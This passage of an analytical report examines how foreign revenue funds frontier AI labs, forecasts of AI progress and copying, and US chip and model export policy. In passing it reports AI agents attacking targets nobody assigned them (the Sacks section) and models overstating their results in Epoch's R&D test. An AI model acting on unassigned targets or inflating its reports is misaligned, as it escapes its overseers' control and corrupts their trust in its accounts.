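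Large buyers can also avoid depending on one model. In an interview with Thompson, quoted in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft's AI products would "rotate through" its own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and any open-weight model. A buyer like this can send its hardest work to the best model and the rest to the cheapest, so the laboratory that paid to develop the best model gets only part of the business.

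### Customers and investors

OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion covered well under half of its $34 billion in costs, which included $19.18 billion for research and development, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Quarterly revenue had reached $6.7 billion by the second quarter of 2026. But OpenAI still expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, according to Sacra, which cites the Financial Times. It projected that its operations would use $63 billion of cash in 2027 alone, according to PitchBook (2026).

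Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion, spent $18.8 billion on computing and made an operating loss of $1.3 billion. About $94 billion of its reported $104 billion net loss is an accounting charge that arose because the company became more valuable.

Ignoring differences in timing, customers had paid for about 70 percent of Anthropic's total spending by June 2026. Michael Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026) gives revenue figures that add up to about $21 billion from 2023 to June 2026. By then Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $132 billion, so it had used about $9 billion of its investors' money.

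About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on the company's IPO filing. American customers contributed about twice as much as foreign customers.

The obvious objection to the loop is that investors could supply the money instead of foreign customers. In the first half of 2026, investors and other financiers provided Anthropic with $110.8 billion, while its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier computing.

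But investors expect customers to pay eventually. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half of that, $447.5 billion, falls before 2031, or about $105 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion. Its cash, short-term investments and credit line came to $146.6 billion, enough for about two years of payments at the first year's rate of $69.8 billion. Investors can therefore support the company through a bad year or two abroad, but they would probably lend less, or on worse terms, if they thought it had lost its foreign markets permanently.

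Governments could pay too. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's computing costs about $39.5 billion a year, less than 5 percent of what the United States spends on defence. A government that believed frontier AI would decide the balance of power could afford that even if its AI companies had no foreign customers. The Chinese government has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, though it has had trouble turning the money into enough good chips.

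### The cloud companies' older customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some of what a foreign customer pays for Claude therefore goes to an American cloud company, which may reinvest it in Anthropic.

These companies also earn far more revenue abroad than the laboratories do. According to their annual reports, Microsoft earned 49 percent of its revenue outside the United States in the year to June 2025, while Google's parent, Alphabet, earned 51 percent and Amazon 31 percent in 2024. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for that year, and Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, but much of the money was for AI data centres.

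Foreign customers clearly help pay for frontier AI, but mostly by buying advertising, office software, ordinary cloud services and household goods. A British shop that advertises on Google helps fund Gemini even if it never uses AI. This is good evidence that foreign income can pay for frontier AI, but not that a large share of the world's AI use is necessary for it. Google could lose many of its foreign AI customers and still keep its advertising revenue, unless people began asking a rival's chatbot the questions they now type into Google.

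### Chinese laboratories' income

The loop from revenue to frontier development is much weaker in China. MiniMax and Zhipu, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed small revenues and large losses in their prospectuses. MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025 and lost $512 million, although part of the loss was an accounting charge. Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025 and lost 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million).

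Over nine months, MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China, about twice Anthropic's foreign share. But its total revenue for that period was so small that it would have paid for less than half a day of Anthropic's computing at the late-2026 rate.

Chinese AI companies' revenue has grown quickly since then. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million by July 2026. It was eyeing annualised sales of $2 billion by September, according to the headline of a Bloomberg story that Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick cite, though that may have been a target rather than a result. Even $2 billion a year would cover only about 5 percent of Anthropic's yearly computing bill. But Moonshot may need less money for each improvement if it can learn from models that others have built.

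Low prices and open weights keep Chinese labs' share of revenue far below their share of tokens. Some labs have started charging companies that host their models or keeping their best models closed, which suggests they also doubt that popularity alone will pay for training.

### Ten more points of the foreign market

Suppose a leading American laboratory wins another ten percentage points of the paid use of AI models outside the United States. The example starts from Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four:

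- The laboratory has revenue of $68 billion a year and a computing budget of $39.5 billion.
- A third of the revenue, $22.7 billion, comes from abroad.
- It has 40 percent of the foreign market, so each point is worth about $0.57 billion a year.
- Out of each extra dollar, it spends 18 cents on serving the customer and 22 cents on resellers, sales and other costs that rise with revenue. It puts the remaining 60 cents into computing for research.

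The first two assumptions come from Anthropic's figures, if the foreign proportion has not changed since 2025. The 40 percent and the 22 cents are guesses.

Ten points bring in $5.7 billion of revenue, of which $3.4 billion is available for research computing. That is 9 percent of the yearly computing budget.

| Change to the assumptions | Added for research | Part of the computing budget |
|---|---|---|
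| None | $3.4 billion | 9% |
| The extra computing costs 50% more than usual | $3.4 billion, but it buys only $2.3 billion worth | 6% |
| A price war leaves 20 cents per extra dollar | $1.1 billion | 3% |
| The laboratory starts with 20% of the foreign market | $6.8 billion | 17% |
| It cuts all its foreign prices by 20% to win the ten points | –$1.0 billion | –3% |

In the last row, foreign use rises by a quarter and prices fall by a fifth. This would be a success if measured by the number of users, but revenue stays the same and the laboratory has more queries to answer.

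Suppose that $26.3 billion, two-thirds of the computing budget, already goes to research. The extra $3.4 billion would raise that by 13 percent. Under Greenblatt's formula, with the same staff, this would make software progress about 5.6 percent faster, or about three weeks of extra progress a year. That could add up over several years, but it is small compared with a lead of several months.

If the laboratory cannot buy more chips at any price, it has to serve the new customers with chips it was using for research. It then loses about $1 billion worth of research computing, or 4 percent, and has $4.4 billion more in cash.

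It also matters who loses the ten points. If Anthropic takes them from OpenAI, America's share doesn't change. Taking them from Chinese laboratories is hard because those laboratories earn so little. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026, according to Epoch AI, and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much. The $5.7 billion in the example would be more than half of those six companies' revenue, including their sales inside China. American laboratories could get it only by persuading people who now use cheap or free models to pay much more.

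### Selling chips to a rival

Nvidia's sales also fund research, but a customer who buys its chips can use them to train models, while a customer who buys answers from Claude can do so only through distillation. This difference matters most when the customer is in China.

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in November 2026, according to Xinhua. That profit would pay for five years of research and development at the $12.9 billion Nvidia spent in its financial year to January 2025, though its research budget has surely grown since. A company with that much profit is very unlikely to be leaving good research undone for lack of money.

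If Nvidia sold China another $5 billion of H200 chips each quarter, at $30,000 apiece, its revenue would rise by about 4 percent. China would get about 670,000 more chips a year, each with roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI expected Huawei's entire 2026 output to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, so the sales would add about three-quarters as much computing power as Huawei does. If Huawei sold fewer chips as a result, China would gain less.

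Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips to China is mostly about developers and denying Huawei revenue, and this example doesn't refute it. But these sales are a poor way to fund American research, because they raise Nvidia's income slightly while greatly increasing a rival's computing power. Chip sales to friendly countries don't have this drawback, although they can still leave American laboratories with fewer chips during a shortage.

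### How much foreign customers explain

If foreign customers always provided a third of Anthropic's revenue, their payments covered just under a quarter of everything the company had spent by June 2026. Some of that money went toward serving them, so their contribution to research was somewhat smaller. On the same assumption, foreign customers covered about 13 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

These proportions overstate the immediate effect of suddenly losing foreign customers. At 60 cents on the dollar, Anthropic would have lost about $6.6 billion for research over the first nine months of 2026. It had around twenty times as much in cash and short-term investments, so it could have trained the same models. The effect would come later, when the large contracts fall due and investors ask who will pay for them. Over five or ten years, a laboratory that could sell only to Americans might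 have to plan for a budget about a third smaller, unless the government or its American customers made up the difference.

The revenue loop therefore only partly reconciles the two views. It gives people who care most about the frontier good reason to want foreign customers who pay well for the best models, but almost no reason to want those who use cheap ones. It also gives them a reason to care about adoption in the United States, which supplies twice as much of Anthropic's income as the rest of the world.

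## How timelines, takeoff speed and ease of copying divide the two sides

Two people can agree on who holds which markets and what those markets earn, yet disagree about exports because their forecasts differ. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* gives the example of a government that expects advanced AI to bring a decisive military advantage. Such a government will probably treat AI as a military resource and keep its best systems even from third countries.

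### Eight worlds

In January 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions about the future and consider two possible answers to each.

The first question is whether progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself, or stays "bounded and jagged", hitting limits for a while and remaining uneven from task to task. The second is whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, for example by theft or distillation. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or focusing on deployment and planning to imitate. The possible answers combine into eight worlds, each with its own best American strategy.

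| World | Progress | Copying | China | Best American strategy | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise to get there first, tighten chip controls as far as possible, manage risks with China | Frontier-first |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Secure the lead, slow down for safety, share selectively with allies | Frontier-first |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and protect the country against AI-enabled attacks | Mixed |
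| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, and export before China does | Mixed |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep funding research, and push adoption early at home and abroad | Mixed |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Spread the gains at home, and export safe systems without hurrying | Domestic diffusion |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make exports central to foreign policy and help to finance them | Adoption-first |
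| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default, as in the contest over 5G | Adoption-first |

Sullivan and Feldman don't use the labels in the last column, but their strategies fit them fairly well. They favour the frontier if superintelligence is coming and copying is hard, and market share if neither is true.

Whether China is racing matters less to the dispute than the other two questions. Exports are the priority both in World 7, where China races, and in World 8, where it doesn't. China's position may also change, since Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start racing "overnight" if America reaches superintelligence.

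Changing the answer about copying makes a much bigger difference. In World 1, where copying is hard, the recommendation is to enforce chip controls as strictly as possible. In World 3, where copying is easy, the same controls might only delay China, and they would be useless if China had good chips of its own. World 3 could also hurt the leading laboratories, because investors won't fund breakthroughs that competitors soon release for free.

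The eight worlds are not equally likely, so counting rows would be a mistake. American export controls can also move the country from one row to another by making copying harder. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the most dangerous worlds.

### Carnegie's grid

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment drew a simpler grid with two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium. They wrote it for middle powers (countries that depend on American or Chinese AI), but an exporter can use it too. The table uses their names and adds the strategies that seem to follow for the United States.

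| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | *Adopt for Advantage*: use AI widely at home, and win foreign customers for chips and clouds | *Tiered Access*: keep the lead and sell it, since customers will pay for the best |
| **Fast progress** | *Transform or Die*: reorganise the economy and its defences faster than rivals do | *Chokepoint World*: protect the frontier and ration access to it |

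In Chokepoint World, large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, labs learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, and America keeps its lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese systems then grows quickly. The US government would have the ability and a reason to restrict the best models much more aggressively than it did in June 2026.

The Carnegie essay points out that the two variables are linked, because progress that depends on enormous computing power would probably be fast and also favour whoever has the most chips. Segal similarly argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers will never catch up if frontier models keep needing colossal resources and also start to improve themselves.

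The premium is small for routine work and large for cyber-defence, so the world can be in two cells at once. Someone who follows the software market and someone who follows cyber conflict could look at the same models in the same month and choose different columns.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that exporting gains a country *G* in a slow world and loses it *L* in a fast world where copying is hard, compared with not exporting. If the chance of the fast world is *p*, the expected gain is

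(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

This is positive only if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the country should export only when it thinks the fast world is less than 10 percent likely.

Timelines matter because chips wear out or become obsolete. If an exported chip is useful for five years, *p* is the chance that the fast world arrives within those five years. That chance can be small even if the chance each year seems worrying.

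| Loss as a multiple of gain (*L*/*G*) | Export if *p* is below | Equivalent chance per year, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.2% |

Two officials who agree that *L* is nine times *G* can still reach opposite conclusions about exports, without either being careless about security or hostile to business. One who puts *p* at 5 percent expects exports to bring a gain of 0.5*G*, while one who puts it at 30 percent expects a loss of 2*G*.

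*p* covers only cases where progress is fast and copying is hard. Someone who gives fast progress a 40 percent chance, and thinks copying would be hard in a quarter of those cases, has a *p* of 10 percent. In the other 30 percent, progress is fast but copying is easy. If exporting makes no difference in those cases, its expected gain shrinks and the threshold falls from 10 to 7 percent.

The rule has weaknesses. *L* depends on the product and the buyer, so selling translation software to Kenya and advanced chips to China need separate calculations. *L* also depends on when the fast world arrives. If AI takes off next year, most chips delivered after that will come too late to matter. If it takes 20 years, China may have good chip factories of its own. Chip controls are most valuable if takeoff happens between those dates. Nobody can measure *L*, which some people think includes the end of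 American independence.

Even so, the rule makes it harder to leave a forecast unstated. Anyone who wants to export despite thinking the loss would be nine times the gain has to explain why the fast world is less than 10 percent likely.

### The plateau that Brookings saw

The commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, published by the think tank Brookings on 26 February 2026, answered Sullivan and Feldman's first question by arguing for a plateau. It said that making models bigger "seems to have hit a wall" and that future progress would come from useful applications. It also said the leading models had become hard to tell apart, like commodities. It therefore supported Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which Sullivan had called "nuts". It argued that strict controls would shut American companies out of the largest chip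 market for little benefit.

Some evidence already pointed the other way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can finish half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It first found that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For more recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold a year.

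Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested several trends on four measures of capability, checking how well each trend predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed a clear acceleration. Models that reason before answering had improved two to three times as fast as models that don't. But those three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train a model by trial and error. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

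Brookings was partly right about one kind of progress. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers track it with a number called loss:

loss = the average of −log(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next).

In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for perplexity, on which lower is better, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning.

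Progress in pretraining then recovered. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, the month of the Brookings commentary, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a year at the new rate would raise the probability a model typically gives the correct next token from, for example, 50 percent to 58 percent, compared with 51 percent at the old rate.

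Observers disagree about how much this acceleration means. The data cover only 13 models and a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks is possible.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then quickly train larger models on computing power it already had. If gw is right, the steep line is a company catching up with its own backlog, and it should flatten.

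Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the capability indexes from Epoch and METR did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

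The results in mathematics are stronger evidence against the plateau. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 AI agents that worked for 88 hours, Live Science reported. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On 4 December, OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. A technology that had stopped improving in February could not have produced these results by December. However, these tasks have checkable answers, so the results refute the plateau more clearly than they show that superintelligence is near.

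### How much AI research AI does

The fast world depends mainly on AI speeding up its own development. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

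A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents finished 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied a lot by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models.

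Small improvements in reliability could have large effects on longer projects. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and nobody corrects the agent. An agent with a 46 percent chance of success at each step finishes about one project in 2,400. At 79 percent it finishes 9 percent of them, and at 95 percent it finishes 60 percent. Real agents can also retry a failed step, which this calculation ignores, but agents that need a person at every stage could become able to work alone quite suddenly.

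Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In a more independent examination, METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

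Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the skills that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

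The best evidence on the other side is Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent training techniques. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the best reached 15 percent of the human method's gain. The models also overstated their results in their reports.

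This was one technique, and the models were soon out of date. But newer models have also fallen short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

AI clearly does a large and growing amount of the labour in AI research, but it has done much less of the inventing, at least where outsiders could test it. If inventing is the bottleneck, more AI labour will speed up progress only to a limited extent. But if progress comes mainly from running many experiments well, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are already close to what we would expect in a fast takeoff.

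### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

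A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose the best public model can finish tasks that take a person eight hours, and that this task length doubles every 3.5 months. A model three months behind can finish tasks of about 4.4 hours, and one six and a half months behind can finish tasks of about 2.2 hours. If the task length doubled only every seven months, those figures would be 5.9 and 4.2 hours.

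The lag also depends on which models one compares. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees think the strongest cannot be safely released. OpenAI's loss data also show a gap between GPT-6.2 and its next model. No public figure measures how far the best unreleased system is ahead of the best public one, but if it is four months ahead, Kimi is seven months behind the frontier rather than three.

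Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy, because competitors can't distil a model they can't query. They could still steal the weights, or learn the method from a departing employee or a published paper. Laboratories evidently take the risk of copying seriously. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and Pachocki hesitated before giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

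But when a lab doesn't release its best model, open-weight models are closer to the best product on the market. Safety concerns could therefore push the leading American labs towards the frontier-first strategy and help Chinese companies win market share, even if nobody in Washington chose either result.

Close rivals can sometimes catch up within hours. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the best-known open problem in computer science. But both companies have huge numbers of advanced chips, so their timing is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese laboratory could have done the same.

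### Sacks's "Goldilocks" claim

David Sacks argued early on that AI was not heading for domination by one model. In an August 2025 post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reproduces, he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and called the situation "Goldilocks". He said five American companies were competing hard and none had all the power. He expected open-source models to offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and many specialised applications to share the value. He acknowledged that all this could change.

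His account of the market has held up well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete closely, and open-weight models have become popular for the reasons he gave. His cost estimate was rough, since Kimi K3 cost more than he estimated and DeepSeek V4 cost far less.

Sacks also saw a clear division of labour in which AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives and needed heavy prompting and checking. This view has held up less well, since by 2026 thousands of agents could work on a mathematical problem for days, and some of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. But people still have to check the results, as OpenAI's failure rates show.

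The Brookings argument has fared worse than Sacks's because it depended on slow progress, while his depended mostly on competition. It could be rebuilt on the ease of copying, and Brookings already cited GLM-5, which Zhipu built with Chinese chips and priced far below comparable American models. But that would be a different argument, and it would have to account for the larger lag in cybersecurity and the models that nobody outside can use.

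### Fast progress with easy copying

Fast progress favours the leader decisively only if followers can't draw on it. When they can, the leader's discoveries speed them up as well. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the leader's research moves it forward at a speed *a* and the follower's own research moves it forward at a slower speed *b*. Each month the follower also closes a fraction *c* of the remaining gap by copying. The gap stops growing when copying makes up exactly for the difference in speed, which happens when the follower is

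(1 − *b*/*a*)/*c*

months behind.

Multiplying both research speeds by ten leaves this lag unchanged, because *b*/*a* stays the same. Parrack's estimate for Forethought was that an American laboratory's research might be about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one's. With that ratio, the lag depends on copying as follows:

| Part of the gap copied each month | Lag at which the follower settles |
|---|---|
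| 32% | 1.5 months |
| 16% | 3 months |
| 8% | 6 months |
| 4% | 12 months |
| None | No limit; it grows by 5.7 months a year |

The measured three-month lag would fit a follower that closes about 16 percent of the gap each month. Real copying is much less smooth, and Chinese labs also make their own discoveries, some of which American labs copy.

A constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up, which is why Sullivan and Feldman would still race in World 3. Even a short period in which only China had superintelligence would leave America vulnerable, and whoever got there first would also start on the next advance first. The frontier-first view can still hold when copying is easy if the leader can use those few months to do something lasting. Otherwise the follower gets every capability a few months later, and the advantage passes to whoever puts it to use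 fastest.

If progress were slow but copying were hard, the leader could keep the better product for years and charge for it, as in Carnegie's Tiered Access. Its market share would then result from leading the frontier, so slow progress alone doesn't prove the adoption-first view.

### What would settle the forecasts

OpenAI's loss curve should help distinguish two explanations of the recent speed-up. If gw is right about the backlog, the curve will flatten in 2027 as OpenAI uses up its delayed improvements. If AI is finding new ways to train AI, the curve should stay steep or get steeper. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. Anthropic has now published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so researchers can check whether two companies with different backlogs follow the same path. They would also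 need to track finished models, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

Epoch's test of invention would be more informative if someone repeated it every few months with new human techniques. A rise in scores from 15 percent to nearly 100 percent on several techniques the models had never seen would be strong evidence for the fast world. If scores stayed low while agents completed more and more routine tasks, invention would look like a bottleneck.

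Measuring how quickly capabilities are copied requires recording when a capability first exists inside a laboratory, as well as when the public gets it. Evaluators with inside access could give a secret test to each unreleased model and to every new Chinese model. The lag that matters to the frontier-first view would be the time between the first unreleased model passing and the first Chinese model passing. Published benchmarks can't show this lag, because they leave out the leader's best systems and developers can train for them.

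American laboratories have stopped releasing their strongest systems in some areas, which also creates a natural experiment on how much Chinese laboratories relied on distillation. If the best Chinese models fall further behind in those areas, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays the same, Chinese laboratories were relying more on their own research, published ideas or theft.

Clear evidence that copying has become harder might come too late to be useful. In the simple model, if the follower went from copying 16 percent of the gap each month to copying 4 percent, its lag would grow from three months to only about six and a half after a year. Current estimates of the lag range from three months to seven, depending on the subject, so officials could spend most of that year unable to tell whether copying had become harder.

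## What each view implies for policy

Officials have to decide on chip licences and model releases before anyone knows which forecast is right. Few people hold any of the three views in a pure form, and the policies that follow from these views overlap more than the public debate suggests. Most of the examples are American because the United States has the most to sell or withhold.

### Decisions about chips

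An adoption-first strategist would sell China all but the newest chips because, as Sriram Krishnan argues, the sales take revenue from Huawei. A frontier-first strategist would refuse to sell them. Anthropic also wants bigger enforcement budgets and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It thinks a chip shortage would hinder distillation too, because training a model on another model's answers still takes a lot of computing power.

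The domestic-diffusion view can support either side of the debate over restricting chip sales to China. Jeffrey Ding thinks Washington worries too much about technology leaking to rivals, which is a reason to loosen the restrictions. But if power comes from using AI across an economy, chips that run AI in Chinese factories could matter as much as chips that train Chinese models. Supporters of this view would at least want American manufacturers and hospitals to get chips first.

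The two sides agree more about selling chips to other countries. Anthropic wants the United States to promote exports of American AI, because American data centres built abroad now would deny Chinese companies a foothold later. Adoption-first strategists say much the same. The two sides differ over what conditions to attach. Those worried about the frontier want a trusted operator, checks on who rents the chips, and no frontier training in countries that might seize the data centre. Those worried about market share think each condition gives buyers a reason to choose Huawei instead.

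### Decisions about models and money

A government that puts adoption first would try to win foreign customers for closed models by promising uninterrupted service, or at least long notice before a cutoff. One that puts frontier capability first would let laboratories release dangerous models in stages, starting with vetted defenders, and accept that some customers would leave.

Those who want AI to spread at home have a separate reason to dislike restrictions by nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the think tank MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. An order like the one in June 2026, which covered foreigners living in America, can therefore interrupt AI work there.

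All three groups could accept open weights for models well behind the frontier. An adoption-first strategist would go further and release models good enough to compete with Kimi and Qwen. Someone who puts domestic use first would want models that a hospital can adapt and run privately, and might not care much which country they came from, as long as someone had checked them.

The groups disagree most about public finance for exports. Adoption-first strategists consider it central because poorer countries often choose the supplier that offers a loan. Frontier-first strategists would rather spend the money on research or security, and supporters of domestic diffusion would spend it on training engineers and modernising public agencies.

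The two views come closest to agreeing on protecting model weights from theft, because a stolen model gives a rival a free product to sell and helps it catch up at the frontier. The remaining disagreement is over how strict security should be, since strict security slows researchers down and limits where a company can host its models.

| Decision | Adoption-first | Frontier-first | Domestic diffusion | Common ground |
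|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to the rival | Sell all but the newest | Refuse, and stop smuggling and remote access | Sell only what users at home don't need | Hold back the newest chips |
| Chip sales to third countries | Sell widely, with few conditions | Sell to trusted operators, with checks | Serve buyers at home first | Sell to close allies |
| Foreign access to closed models | Promise continuous service | Release dangerous models in stages | Avoid rules that interrupt work at home | Keep ordinary models available |
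| Release of open weights | Compete with the best open models | Release only models well behind the frontier | Release models that organisations can adapt | Release older and smaller models |
| Public finance for exports | Offer loans and insurance | Support secure projects only | Spend the money at home | Very little |
| Security of model weights | Protect the product | Protect against foreign spies, even at high cost | Protect without slowing use | Prevent theft |

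### The diffusion rule and its repeal

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to ration AI chips by country. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere but largely exempted buyers from 18 close allies. It capped imports for roughly 120 other countries.

The caps were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That was 0.25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, didn't count toward the cap.

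Approved American cloud companies could build beyond the caps if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group. These terms prioritised frontier leadership while still allowing exports. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the offer as access to large clusters and the most advanced American models for those who accepted security conditions.

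The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS removed most of it in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It also removed the export category for model weights. That category governed lawful transfers and did not prevent theft, so removing it hardly changes how secure the weights are.

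### The American AI Exports Program

Trump's July 2025 executive order shifted policy from rationing AI exports to promoting them. It required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days and invite groups of companies to propose complete packages, from chips to applications. Each proposal must name its target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help the companies want. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

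In October 2025 the department opened the programme by asking the public how it should work, including what a full package should contain and who could join a group. The order set no target for sales or market share, so David Sacks's 80 percent figure never became an official test of success. Counting approved packages would be a poor substitute for such a target, because a foreign government still has to choose a package, find land and electricity for it, and wait for chips during a shortage. Some buyers would also have bought American products anyway.

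A package also has to comply with export controls. The programme is meant to attract customers like Indonesia, but under the remote-access rule a locally owned data centre there needs a licence for its chips, while an American-owned one can qualify for the exemption. Together, the two policies favour selling computing power as a service over selling chips.

### What the H200 licences delivered

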